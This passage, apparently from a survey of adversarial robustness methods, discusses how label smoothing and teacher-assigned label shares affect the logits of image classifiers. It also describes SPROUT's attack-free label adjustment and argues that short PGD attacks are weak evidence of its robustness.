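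The label's effect on the loss fits this account. Training lowers a wrong class's logit only while the class's probability exceeds its share of the label. If a teacher gives "truck" a share of 0.15, the network can keep using wheels as a feature until the probability of "truck" passes 0.15. Uniform smoothing with α = 0.2 gives "truck" a share of only 0.02, and gives the same share to "bird", which has no wheels. At α = 0.9, each share rises to 0.09, but the loss also pulls the probability of "bird" up to 0.09. This equalises the wrong classes, much as Müller and colleagues found for smoothing alone.

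The evidence is mostly correlational. Wei and colleagues show that sharing and robust accuracy fall together, but they do not establish which causes the other. Networks also begin to memorise hard examples at about the same stage of training, and the two explanations are compatible. A network that memorises an odd-looking automobile probably relies on details that other classes and most other automobiles lack.

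### SPROUT: changing labels without attacks

SPROUT (self-progressing robust training) also adjusts the labels during training, using a form of label smoothing with adjustable parameters. But it generates no adversarial examples, so it is closer to smoothing alone than to the other methods in this section. Omitting the training attack saves computation but removes the attack's direct influence on the logits around each image.

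The results of Goibert and Dohmatob suggest that changing the labels during training does not in itself replace that pressure. High accuracy under a short PGD attack would therefore be weak evidence that SPROUT makes networks robust. Its networks would have to withstand the stronger attacks that reduced the accuracy of heavily smoothed networks to almost zero.
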